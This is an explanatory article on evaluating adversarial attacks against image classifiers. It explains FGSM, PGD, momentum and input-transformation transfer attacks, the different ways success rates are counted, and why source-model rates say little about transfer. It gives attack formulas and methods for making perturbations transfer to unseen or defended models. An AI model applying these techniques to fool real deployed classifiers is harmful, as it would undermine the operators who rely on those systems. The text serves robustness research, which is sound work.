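# Fair comparison of adversarial attacks: white-box and black-box success rates, and PGD and AutoAttack as baselines

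## What an adversarial attack is and how its success is counted

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network scores each label on a fixed list for a photograph and returns the highest-scoring one. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to notice can make such networks fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example, in which a network labelled a panda a gibbon after its pixel values were changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

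Researchers have since published hundreds of attacks, which they rank mostly by attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack works. That share depends on how large a change the attacker may make and how much of the model the attacker can see. It also depends on how researchers count successes, so two papers can report 30% and 12.5% for the same attack on the same model and both be correct.

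### Budgets and goals

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image x that the model correctly classifies with label c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the model gives z a label other than c, z is a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is meant to be small enough that a person would still give both images the same label.

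Two distances dominate the literature. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |zᵢ − xᵢ|. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, √Σ(zᵢ − xᵢ)². A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 may move every one of them by 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of that kind has an L2 length of about 12. Driving one value from black to full brightness has an L2 length of only 1, yet it exceeds the L∞ budget about thirty-two times over. So a success rate under one distance does not translate into a rate under the other. (Some papers write the budget as 8 and others as 8/255; the difference is only whether pixel values run to 255 or to 1.)

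Success also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular label chosen in advance. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses ImageNet, a photograph collection with so many classes that an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The paper therefore adds an attack that targets the label to which the model gives the lowest probability. Targeted attacks generally need more work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that transfer from one model to another, allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

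### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model (the model the attack is meant to fool), including its weights and therefore its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients and must use transfer, queries or both.

A transfer attack crafts its examples on a source model that the attacker has, then sends them unchanged to the target. (Papers also call the source a surrogate or substitute, and the target a victim.) A query attack sends trial images to the target and uses its outputs to improve them. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, separates targets that return a score for every label, those that return scores for only the top few, and those that return only the winning label. With scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring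 how the scores change, or can try random changes and keep those that help. With only the winning label, attacks usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies and reduce its distance to the original.

These situations correspond to different real attackers. A malware author with no way to test a file against the victim's filter can rely only on transfer. Someone running an encrypted copy of a model on their own machine can query it as often as they like.

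### From one gradient step to PGD

Most of the attacks in these comparisons descend from one formula. A classifier's loss is a number that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy does this in one step:

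x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the true label and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one slope for each pixel value, which is how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive, negative or zero.

For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly Σδᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which is why the attack uses the sign of the slope. The sum then equals ε·Σ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why invisible changes are enough to fool a model. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output can shift by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

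Take four pixel values on the 0–255 scale, with invented slopes, and a budget of 8/255.

| Original value | Slope of the loss | After a step of 8 | After clipping to a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.002 | 128 | 128 |
| 200 | −0.05 | 192 | 192 |
| 3 | −0.0001 | −5 | 0 |
| 250 | +0.03 | 258 | 255 |

The third value has almost no influence on the loss but still gets the full step, limited only by the bottom of the scale. The loss rises by about 0.57 under the linear estimate, and the second value accounts for 0.40 of that. In the formula for a targeted attack in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker replaces y with the wanted label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t.

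FGSM trusts slopes measured at the original image all the way to the edge of the budget, and on a deep network those slopes change along the way. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), with x₀ = x

Clip moves any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest allowed value. They used α = 1, so each pixel value moved by one unit per step, and their rule gives ten steps for a budget of 8. This method is known as I-FGSM, or the basic iterative method.

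Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard version after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its update under L∞ is the same as in I-FGSM, since projecting onto the allowed region means clipping each value. Unlike I-FGSM, PGD starts from a random point inside the region, so an attacker can rerun it from other points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of 2. Suppose the value 120 from the table starts at 117 and its slope stays positive. It reaches 127 in five steps, the sixth would take it to 129, and clipping holds it at 128. If the slope had changed sign on the way, the value would have turned back, which FGSM cannot do. Under L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shortens the total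 change to ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found models on which plain PGD falls well short, and built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, partly in response.

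PGD also serves as a training tool. Adversarial training feeds a model adversarial examples while it learns, and Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack handles the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples, which reduced their model's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger budgets, the networks had no resistance to PGD, because they had fitted the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces. Training against PGD worked much better, and networks trained that way are the "defended" or "robust" targets in most later comparisons.

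### Three ways to count a success

Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack an adversarial image, whether or not it fools the model. This usage is widespread, so anyone reporting a success rate must still decide which outputs count as successes and what total to divide by.

Wang and colleagues count an attack's output as a success if the target model's label for it differs from the true label, and they divide the number of successes by the total number of outputs. Errors that the model would have made without the attack therefore raise the success rate.

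*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which tests black-box attacks on strongly defended models, counts a success when the model's prediction for the attacked image A(x) differs from its prediction for the original image x, f(A(x)) ≠ f(x), regardless of the true label. This definition is meant to make the success rate depend less on the model's initial accuracy.

Suya and colleagues found an implicit assumption in the attacks they surveyed that only images the model already labels correctly are attacked. The denominator of the success rate then includes only those images.

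Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images before any attack. An attack then makes it misclassify 100 of the other 800. The attack also changes the model's answer on 40 of the original 200, each time to another wrong label, and leaves the other 160 answers unchanged.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the true one, all images (Wang and colleagues) | 200 + 100 = 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
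| Prediction changes, all images (Djilani and colleagues) | 100 + 40 = 140 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Label becomes wrong, only images right beforehand (Suya and colleagues) | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |

Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still gets right under attack. Here it is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. It equals 100% minus the 30% figure, not 100% minus either of the other two.

An attack that returned every image unchanged would score 20% by the count in the top row and zero by the other two. The changed-prediction count also counts a success when the attack turns a wrong answer into a right one. All three counts agree if the model classifies every test image correctly before the attack, so filtering the images first would remove the problem for a single target. With several targets, a milder form of the problem remains because each model classifies a different set of images correctly.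 The experimenter then has to use a separate denominator for each target or keep only the images that all of them classify correctly.

The differences show up in published numbers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM scores 36.5% on VGG-16, an ordinary network, and VMI-FGSM, a later variant that also uses gradients from around the current image, scores 70.8%. On an adversarially trained target, the gap shrinks to about two points, with scores of 39.7% and 41.9%, and weak and middling attacks alike score close to 40%. The most likely explanation is that this model misclassifies slightly under 40% of the images without any attack, and that the attacks add very little.

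Djilani and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 59.56% for Swin-L, a large and heavily defended model, and a success rate of 25.98% for AutoAttack against it. Counting every wrong answer under attack as a success would have given about 40%. On their definition, the 14.5-point difference would be images that Swin-L already got wrong and on which its answer didn't change. They warn that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only for a model that makes no errors on clean images. Subtracting one from 100% to get the other therefore gives the wrong figure for nearly every ImageNet model.

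### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images on which no allowed change causes an error. An experiment measures the share on which a particular attack failed to find a change that causes an error. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may mean either that none exists or that the attack searched badly. The measured accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. Djilani and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard for these distance budgets even for a single-layer network, which makes it impractical for networks of realistic size.

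A network's measured accuracy under attack can fall simply because the attack uses more computation. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM. Under PGD with one start, it was 93.2% with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100. With 20 random starts per image, it was 90.4% with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100. This last run used fifty times as many gradient steps per image as the 40-step run with one start, and a more thorough attack might lower the accuracy further.

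They also give an example in which simple logic shows that a high reported accuracy came from a weak attack. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy for a defence at a budget of 0.7, but had tested it only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can label that square correctly 70% of the time across ten digits.

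An attack's success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve with the same budget and access. A paper that tests its defence against a weak attack makes the defence look strong. A paper proposing a new attack can make that attack look better by running older attacks with too few steps or restarts.

### Two figures under the name "white-box rate"

Papers use "white-box" for two different quantities, often in similar-looking tables. Wang and colleagues use both senses in one list of terms. They describe a white-box attack as one with full access to the victim, but they also call the surrogate in a transfer attack "the white-box model".

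In a transfer table, the white-box column usually holds the source success rate, the rate on the model that supplied the gradients. Wang and colleagues crafted their examples on ResNet-50, and I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of the images against that same network, which confirms that the optimisation worked. The targets are other models, whose gradients the attack never used.

In a robustness evaluation, the white-box success rate comes from attacking the target itself with full access. Mądry and colleagues ran both white-box and transfer attacks on a defended CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used gradients from an independently trained copy with the same defence, and to 86.0% when it used gradients from a copy trained only on clean images.

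That last attack has a success rate of 14.0% when measured against the true label over all images, but 12.7 points of that are errors the network made before the attack. Among images the network originally classified correctly, the rate is roughly 1.5%. In a transfer table, the figure under "white-box" would be how often the examples fooled the undefended copy they were generated on. The table would omit the 50% error rate produced by an attack with full access to the defended network.

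## One source model and its targets: why a white-box rate near 100% says little about transfer

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs many transfer attacks under the same conditions, so it shows how weakly the source success rate and the transfer rate are connected. Each untargeted attack gets ten steps of 1.6/255 within an L∞ budget of 16/255, on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Unless stated otherwise, all gradients come from one convolutional network, ResNet-50.

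The finished images then go to twelve targets. Seven are ordinary networks. Three of these are convolutional (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and four are vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The other five targets are defences. One is an adversarially trained network, and another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The remaining three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to clean the image before a classifier processes it.

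These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the attacks on some of the models:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 22.9 |
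| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 44.3 |

The success rates of I-FGSM and MEF differ by only 0.3 points on the source model, but ViT misclassifies 75 of the 1,000 images after I-FGSM and 684 after MEF. FGSM fails on half the images against the source model, whose gradient it uses, yet it beats I-FGSM on all twelve targets (by less than a point on the adversarially trained and smoothed ones). Its success rate is also higher on VGG-16 than on the source, which can happen if VGG-16 is the more fragile network.

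The source rate is also a weak predictor of transfer across the whole group of attacks that differ only in how they compute or use the gradient. The 26 that take more than one step have source rates between 95.5% and 100%, while their rates on ViT run from 7.5% to 68.4%. Of these 26, the five with the lowest source rates come second to sixth in the benchmark's overall average, and none of the eight with exactly 100.0% on the source averages more than 54.7%. A low source rate is not a sign of good transfer either, since FGSM has the lowest of all and transfers poorly.

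Results are similar when the source model varies instead of the attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and reports no consistent link between that accuracy and how well adversarial examples crafted on a model transfer to other models.

### The source inside the average

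Wang and colleagues rank attacks by their average success rate over all thirteen models, including the source. A source rate of 99.6% adds 7.7 points to that average, regardless of how well the attack transfers to the other twelve. The last column below gives the average without the source, recalculated from the individual rates.

| Attack | Printed average, 13 models | Average over the 12 targets |
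|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 |

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 points to 7.0. The order of these five attacks stays the same because four of them have nearly the same success rate on the source model, which raises their scores by nearly the same amount. The distortion is greatest for an attack that succeeds on its source model but rarely on others.

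*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) chooses images and computes averages differently. It normally uses 500 images that every source and target model classifies correctly before the attack, and it leaves the source out of its averages. With ResNet-50 as the source, PGD succeeds on 100.0% of the images against the source and on 8.8%, 3.0% and 6.8% against three other models, an average of 6.2%. MEF also reaches 100.0% against the source but averages 49.4% against the other three, about eight times PGD's average. Including the source would raise the averages to roughly 30% for PGD and 62% for MEF, reducing the ratio to about two.

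### The column that stays near 40%

Clean errors probably account for most of the success rates near 40% on the adversarially trained target. Wang and colleagues don't report that network's clean error, so this is an inference, but their targeted results support it.

A network that mislabels a clean photograph will very rarely assign it the one label in a thousand that the attacker wanted, so clean errors add almost nothing to a targeted success rate. On the adversarially trained network, every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS scores 0.3% or less. OPS scores 45.2%, which is hard to reconcile with its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Low targeted rates alone would be weak evidence, because targeted attacks transfer badly to most models, but combined with untargeted rates that barely vary between attacks, they make clean error the best explanation.

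The defence is a serious one. It comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), which revived the FGSM training that Mądry and colleagues had seen fail. Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training with a random starting point for each training example can be as effective as PGD training, which takes more compute.

If the clean error is close to I-FGSM's 39.7%, that attack has almost no effect on this network. MEF, at 47.6%, would then add about 8 points of error, or 13% of the images the network classified correctly before the attack. The randomised-smoothing column shows the same pattern, with 26.2% for I-FGSM, 27.4% for MI-FGSM and rates near zero for most targeted attacks. Excluding these two columns as well as the source widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM to 8.3 points.

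### Two linear classifiers

Two very small models can show how an attack succeeds completely on one model but pushes the other away from an error. Each model multiplies four inputs by its weights and adds the results. This sum is called the margin, and the model is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

- Source weights: (1, −1, 2, 0.5)
- Target weights: (1, 1, 0.5, −1)
- Input: (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0)

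The source's margin on this input is 2 and the target's is 1, so both models classify it correctly. The attacker sees only the source and may change each feature by at most 0.5. The strongest attack on the source shifts every feature by the full 0.5 against the sign of its source weight, which is FGSM applied to a linear model.

| Input | Change | Effect on the source's margin | Effect on the target's margin |
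|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Total | | −2.25 | +0.25 |

The attack succeeds on the source, lowering its margin from 2 to −0.25, but it raises the target's margin from 1 to 1.25, so the target still classifies the input correctly.

In general, with source weights sᵢ and target weights tᵢ, the attack lowers the source's margin by ε·Σ|sᵢ| and the target's by ε·Σtᵢ·sign(sᵢ). The first expression doesn't include the target's weights, so the source rate can't be used to predict the target's unless there is a separate reason to think the two sets of weights agree in sign, especially where the target's weights are large. Attacks do transfer between real networks because the networks learned from the same photographs and so have much in common.

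If the source's fourth weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5, its margin on this input still starts at 2 and ends at −0.25, so the source's result is the same. But the attack now moves the fourth input up instead of down, and the target's margin drops to 0.25 instead of rising to 1.25. The target still classifies the input correctly, but only narrowly.

A failed transfer also does not show that the target is robust. With the same budget, an attacker who knew the target's weights could lower its margin by 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.75, to −0.75.

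### Overfitting to the source

The linear example can't explain why I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so ten small steps end exactly where one large step does. The difference in transfer has to come from the curvature of real networks.

On a curved loss surface, I-FGSM measures the slope again after each step and follows it. Some of the directions it follows raise the loss of many networks trained on photographs, while others steeply raise the loss of one particular ResNet-50 but not of other networks. Nothing in the attack separates the two kinds, so it uses both whenever they raise the source model's loss. This is similar to overfitting, where a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. In a transfer attack, the source model corresponds to the training data and the target to the new data.

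*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes FGSM as "underfitting" the source model and the basic iterative method as "overfitting" it by moving greedily into poor local optima. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes a related failure at the pixel level, where the perturbation may depend on places where the source is sensitive but which the target smooths over or ignores.

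Some of FGSM's advantage on the targets may also come from making larger changes, since it usually uses more of the same budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 units. Under the benchmark's settings, I-FGSM moves a value that far only if its slope keeps the same sign for all ten steps. A value that goes up seven times and down three times ends just 6.4 units from where it started.

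Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones on ImageNet. They concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model. Wang and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2017) with the first attack on several source models at once, and Dong and colleagues (2018) with MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterative attack. Momentum largely overturned the advice to prefer single-step attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM beats FGSM on VGG-16, ViT and most of the other targets, though FGSM is slightly ahead on DiffPure.

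### What makes examples transfer

MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient from earlier steps to keep. Dividing each step's gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all the gradients on the same scale, so a single large one can't dominate the total.

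In an invented example with μ = 1, one pixel value has scaled slopes of +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. MI-FGSM follows the running total, which is 3, 2, 4 and 3. Because the total is always positive, MI-FGSM moves the value up four times, and it ends 6.4 units higher. A slope that keeps returning to the same sign is more likely to reflect a lasting feature of the image than one that flips at every step. Using the running total raises the success rate on ViT from 7.5% to 14.5% and changes the rate on the source model by 0.3 points.

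Wang and colleagues also say that fast convergence helps transfer, but their own figures are mixed. A version of MI-FGSM with Nesterov's look-ahead step scores 1.7 points above MI-FGSM's printed average, while AI-FGTM, which uses the Adam optimiser, scores 2.0 points below it.

Averaging gradients over nearby points as well as over time gives a larger gain. VMI-FGSM samples random points around the current image and corrects the image's gradient by the difference between the average gradient at those points and its own. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the corrected gradient equals the neighbourhood's average. Averaging mostly removes slopes that exist only at one exact point and keeps those that the whole neighbourhood shares. The success rate on ViT rises from 14.5% to 31.9%, but each step requires many more gradient computations.

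Input transformations apply the same idea to changes that a photograph could plausibly undergo. DIM, an early attack of this kind, randomly resizes the image, pads it to a fixed size, and computes the gradient through the result. A perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the source model's filters loses its effect when the image shrinks by a few pixels, so the gradients do not consistently favor it. Adding DIM to MI-FGSM raises the success rate from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT, while the rate on the source model falls slightly, to 98.7%. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reaches 96.8% on VGG-16 and 54.3% on ViT.

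Each transformed copy acts a little like a different source model. The direct way to get that variety is to use several real ones. When Wang and colleagues craft examples on all four convolutional networks at once, by the plainest method of combining them, the average over the nine remaining models is 52.2%. MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7% on the same nine. (Both figures are recalculations. The printed average for the four-source attack is 66.8%, because it includes all four sources.)

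Other attacks look for a flat region of high loss. Suppose a loss of 2 is enough to change the label, and an attack could stop at either of two points. At the first, the source's loss spikes to 9 but falls to 1 a short distance away. At the second, it reaches only 6 but stays above 5 for some way in every direction. Both points fool the source, and an attack that only maximises the loss would end at the first. If the target's loss surface has the same shape but is shifted a short distance to one side, the target's loss is 1 at the first point and still more than 5 at the second, so only the second transfers.

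RAP searches for such plateaus by adding, at each step, the small disturbance that lowers the loss most, and then raising the loss at that disturbed point:

max over allowed x′ of [ min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ of L(θ, x′ + n, y) ]

MEF also works against the worst point in the neighbourhood, which it approximates by sampling, and it has the best average of the gradient attacks. PGN, which penalises steep gradients instead, comes second. These results suggest that flatness helps transfer, but they don't settle the question. GNP also penalises steep gradients, yet its printed average is 43.6%, compared with 70.6% for PGN. The benchmark compares complete attacks that differ in several ways, so it doesn't show how much of MEF's or PGN's advantage comes from flatness and how much from the extra gradients they average. Some attacks in the benchmark transfer worse than VMI-FGSM even though they are newer.

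### Targeted attacks

The gap in success rate between source and target models is widest when the attacker wants one particular label. The Po+Trip attack uses a loss function that pulls the output towards the chosen label and away from the true one. After 300 steps on ResNet-50, its images get the chosen label 100.0% of the time on ResNet-50, 5.0% on VGG-16 and 0.8% on ViT.

Targeted examples are harder to transfer because they must land in one region out of a thousand, while an untargeted example only has to push the target model out of the true label's region in any direction. Two networks may have roughly the same boundary around "panda" but completely different regions beyond it. BFA, which was built for untargeted attacks, has an untargeted success rate of 98.4% on the source model and 94.1% on VGG-16. Its targeted success rates are 24.8% and 4.2%.

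Some targeted attacks do transfer, but the source rate doesn't identify them. Five of the attacks that Wang and colleagues ran with chosen labels reach 100.0% on ResNet-50:

| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| SU | 100.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| DeCoWA | 100.0 | 20.7 | 7.2 |
| BSR | 100.0 | 27.2 | 4.4 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 |

L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. The Logit attack, which maximises the chosen label's raw score, has a success rate of only 57.2% on the source model, but its 22.8% on VGG-16 is more than four times Po+Trip's rate.

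With transfer rates this low, including the source model in the average can reverse a ranking. SU, which trains its perturbation on a random crop as well as on the whole image, has a printed average of 10.8%, while IDAA, which mixes regions of adversarial images, has 8.7%. SU ranks higher only because it reaches 100.0% on the source, ResNet-50, where IDAA reaches 34.3%. Without the source, SU averages 3.4% and IDAA 6.6%, and IDAA is ahead on all seven undefended targets.

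The plain multi-source attack is a more extreme case. Its reported average for chosen labels is 26.2%. The results suggest that its sources are the same four convolutional networks as in the untargeted experiment. If so, the average over the other nine models is 0.3%.

### What the source rate can still check

An attacker with a network's gradients, ten steps and a budget of 16/255 should almost always fool that network if it has no defence. A multi-step attack that does much worse probably has a fault. The steps may be too small, the code may scale pixels differently from the network's preprocessing, or a sign error may lower the loss instead of raising it. Checking the source rate is a quick way to catch such faults before reading the transfer results.

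The targeted multi-source results show why the check matters. SVRE and AdaEA both combine the gradients of several source networks. In their untargeted form, SVRE succeeds on 98.8% of images against ResNet-50 and AdaEA on 100.0% against VGG-16. In their targeted form, they succeed on only 9.2% and 0.5%, although both networks are presumably still among the sources. Both targeted attacks also score close to zero on most of the unseen models, but this is weak evidence about whether the methods transfer, because the optimisation itself seems to have failed. Logit's 57.2% after 300 steps is suspect for the same reason, even though its transfer rates are respectable.

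A somewhat low source rate can also be harmless. FGSM takes only one step, and an attack that calculates its gradients on altered copies of the image isn't designed to maximize success on the original. Untargeted DeCoWA, which bends and stretches the image before each gradient calculation, has one of the lower source rates in the benchmark, 92.6% on ResNet-50, but it succeeds on 98.7% of images against VGG-16, whose gradients it never used.

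## Re-tuned comparisons: when older transfer attacks beat newer ones

Transfer rates can rank attacks wrongly even when every attack faces the same images and targets, because one attack may have used more computation than another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, give an example with Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target. VT averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image at each step, and with 20 copies it succeeded on 68.62% of images. DI, an older attack, randomly resizes and pads the image, and with one copy it succeeded on 65.38%. When DI also got 20 copies, its rate rose to 76.46%. The newer attack went from 3 points ahead to 8 points behind. (VMI-FGSM and DIM, in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, are VT and DI with momentum added.)

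### Five families of attack

Zhao and colleagues sorted 23 attacks, published between 2018 and 2023, by the part of the procedure that each one changes.

| Family | What the attack changes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | How it combines gradients from successive steps | MI, NI, PI |
| Input augmentation | The image, before it computes the gradient | DI, TI, SI, VT, Admix |
| Feature disruption | The loss, which now measures change in an inner layer of the network | TAP, AA, ILA, FIA, NAA |
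| Surrogate refinement | The source model's training or its gradient calculation | SGM, LinBP, RFA, IAA, DSM |
| Generative modelling | The whole procedure: a trained network produces the perturbation in one pass | GAP, CDA, GAPF, BIA, TTP |

Attacks from the same family do the same job, so a paper introducing a new one should show that it works better than the others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, examined the comparisons in the 23 original papers. Only ten compared the new attack directly with another from its own family, and none of the five input-augmentation papers did. A common substitute was to compare attacks A and B combined with B alone. The Admix paper, for instance, compared Admix plus SI with SI alone. A gain there shows that Admix adds something to SI, but not which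 of the two is the better attack.

The number of steps also made comparisons unfair. The gradient-stabilisation attacks (MI, NI and PI) reach their best transfer rates within about 10 steps, and further steps leave the rate flat or lower it. The other iterative attacks need more steps to converge. A shared limit of 10 steps therefore stops some attacks too early, while a shared limit of 50 runs the gradient-stabilisation attacks past their peak. Zhao and colleagues gave the gradient-stabilisation attacks 10 steps and the others 50. They recommend that every paper plot the transfer rate against the number of steps, which would reveal both problems.

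### DI against its successors

For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks all classify correctly, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source. Each input-augmentation attack got five copies per step. These are the success rates in per cent, with plain PGD for reference:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
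|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| DI (2019) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| TI (2019) | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| SI (2020) | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| VT (2021) | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Admix (2021) | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DI performs best of the five attacks on all four targets, and Admix, one of the two newest, performs worst on all four. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how much each method varies the image, which they measure by the change in the model's score for its top label. DI changes the score by 0.23 and Admix by −0.035, while the other three attacks change it far less (VT by 0.000091, SI by 0.00039 and TI by 0.0017). The explanation fits DI's lead but not much else. VT has a smaller value than SI but beats it on every target, and Admix changes the score about twenty times as much as TI does, though in the opposite direction.

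One objection to the method is that it makes techniques that work mainly in combination look poor. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack with its core technique only, so they tested Admix without the SI scaling that its inventors combined it with.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives the same order as Zhao and colleagues when the resizing attack also uses several copies. DEM, which averages gradients over several differently resized copies, scores 68.1%, while Admix averages 56.6%. DEM resembles DI with more copies but isn't an exact match, because it also changes the resizing factors. The benchmark seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues if Admix is instead compared with DIM, the single-copy form of the attack, which averages 49.6%.

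The input-augmentation figures are the same in the 2022 version and the later one, but those for SGM, IAA and RFA changed. SGM, which draws more of the gradient from a network's skip connections, has a success rate on DenseNet-121 of 90.3% in the 2022 version and 79.1% in the later version's main table.

### DiffPure and the clean error rate

DiffPure and NRP are both image-cleaning defences, yet they fail against opposite attacks. The table gives each defence's error rate, in per cent, on clean images and under four attacks. AT is a network adversarially trained with an L∞ budget.

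| Images | NRP | DiffPure | AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| DI | 81.4 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| CDA | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 |
| RFA (L∞ version) | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 |

DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that learned to turn noise into pictures. Fine-grained perturbations disappear along with the noise. CDA's generator produces smooth, large-scale patterns, and RFA takes its gradients from an adversarially trained source, which also gives smoother perturbations. Both kinds largely survive. NRP's training used smooth perturbations, so it removes CDA's patterns but leaves most of PGD's. (CDA's 3.9% is lower than NRP's own error on clean images, which is odd, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter.)

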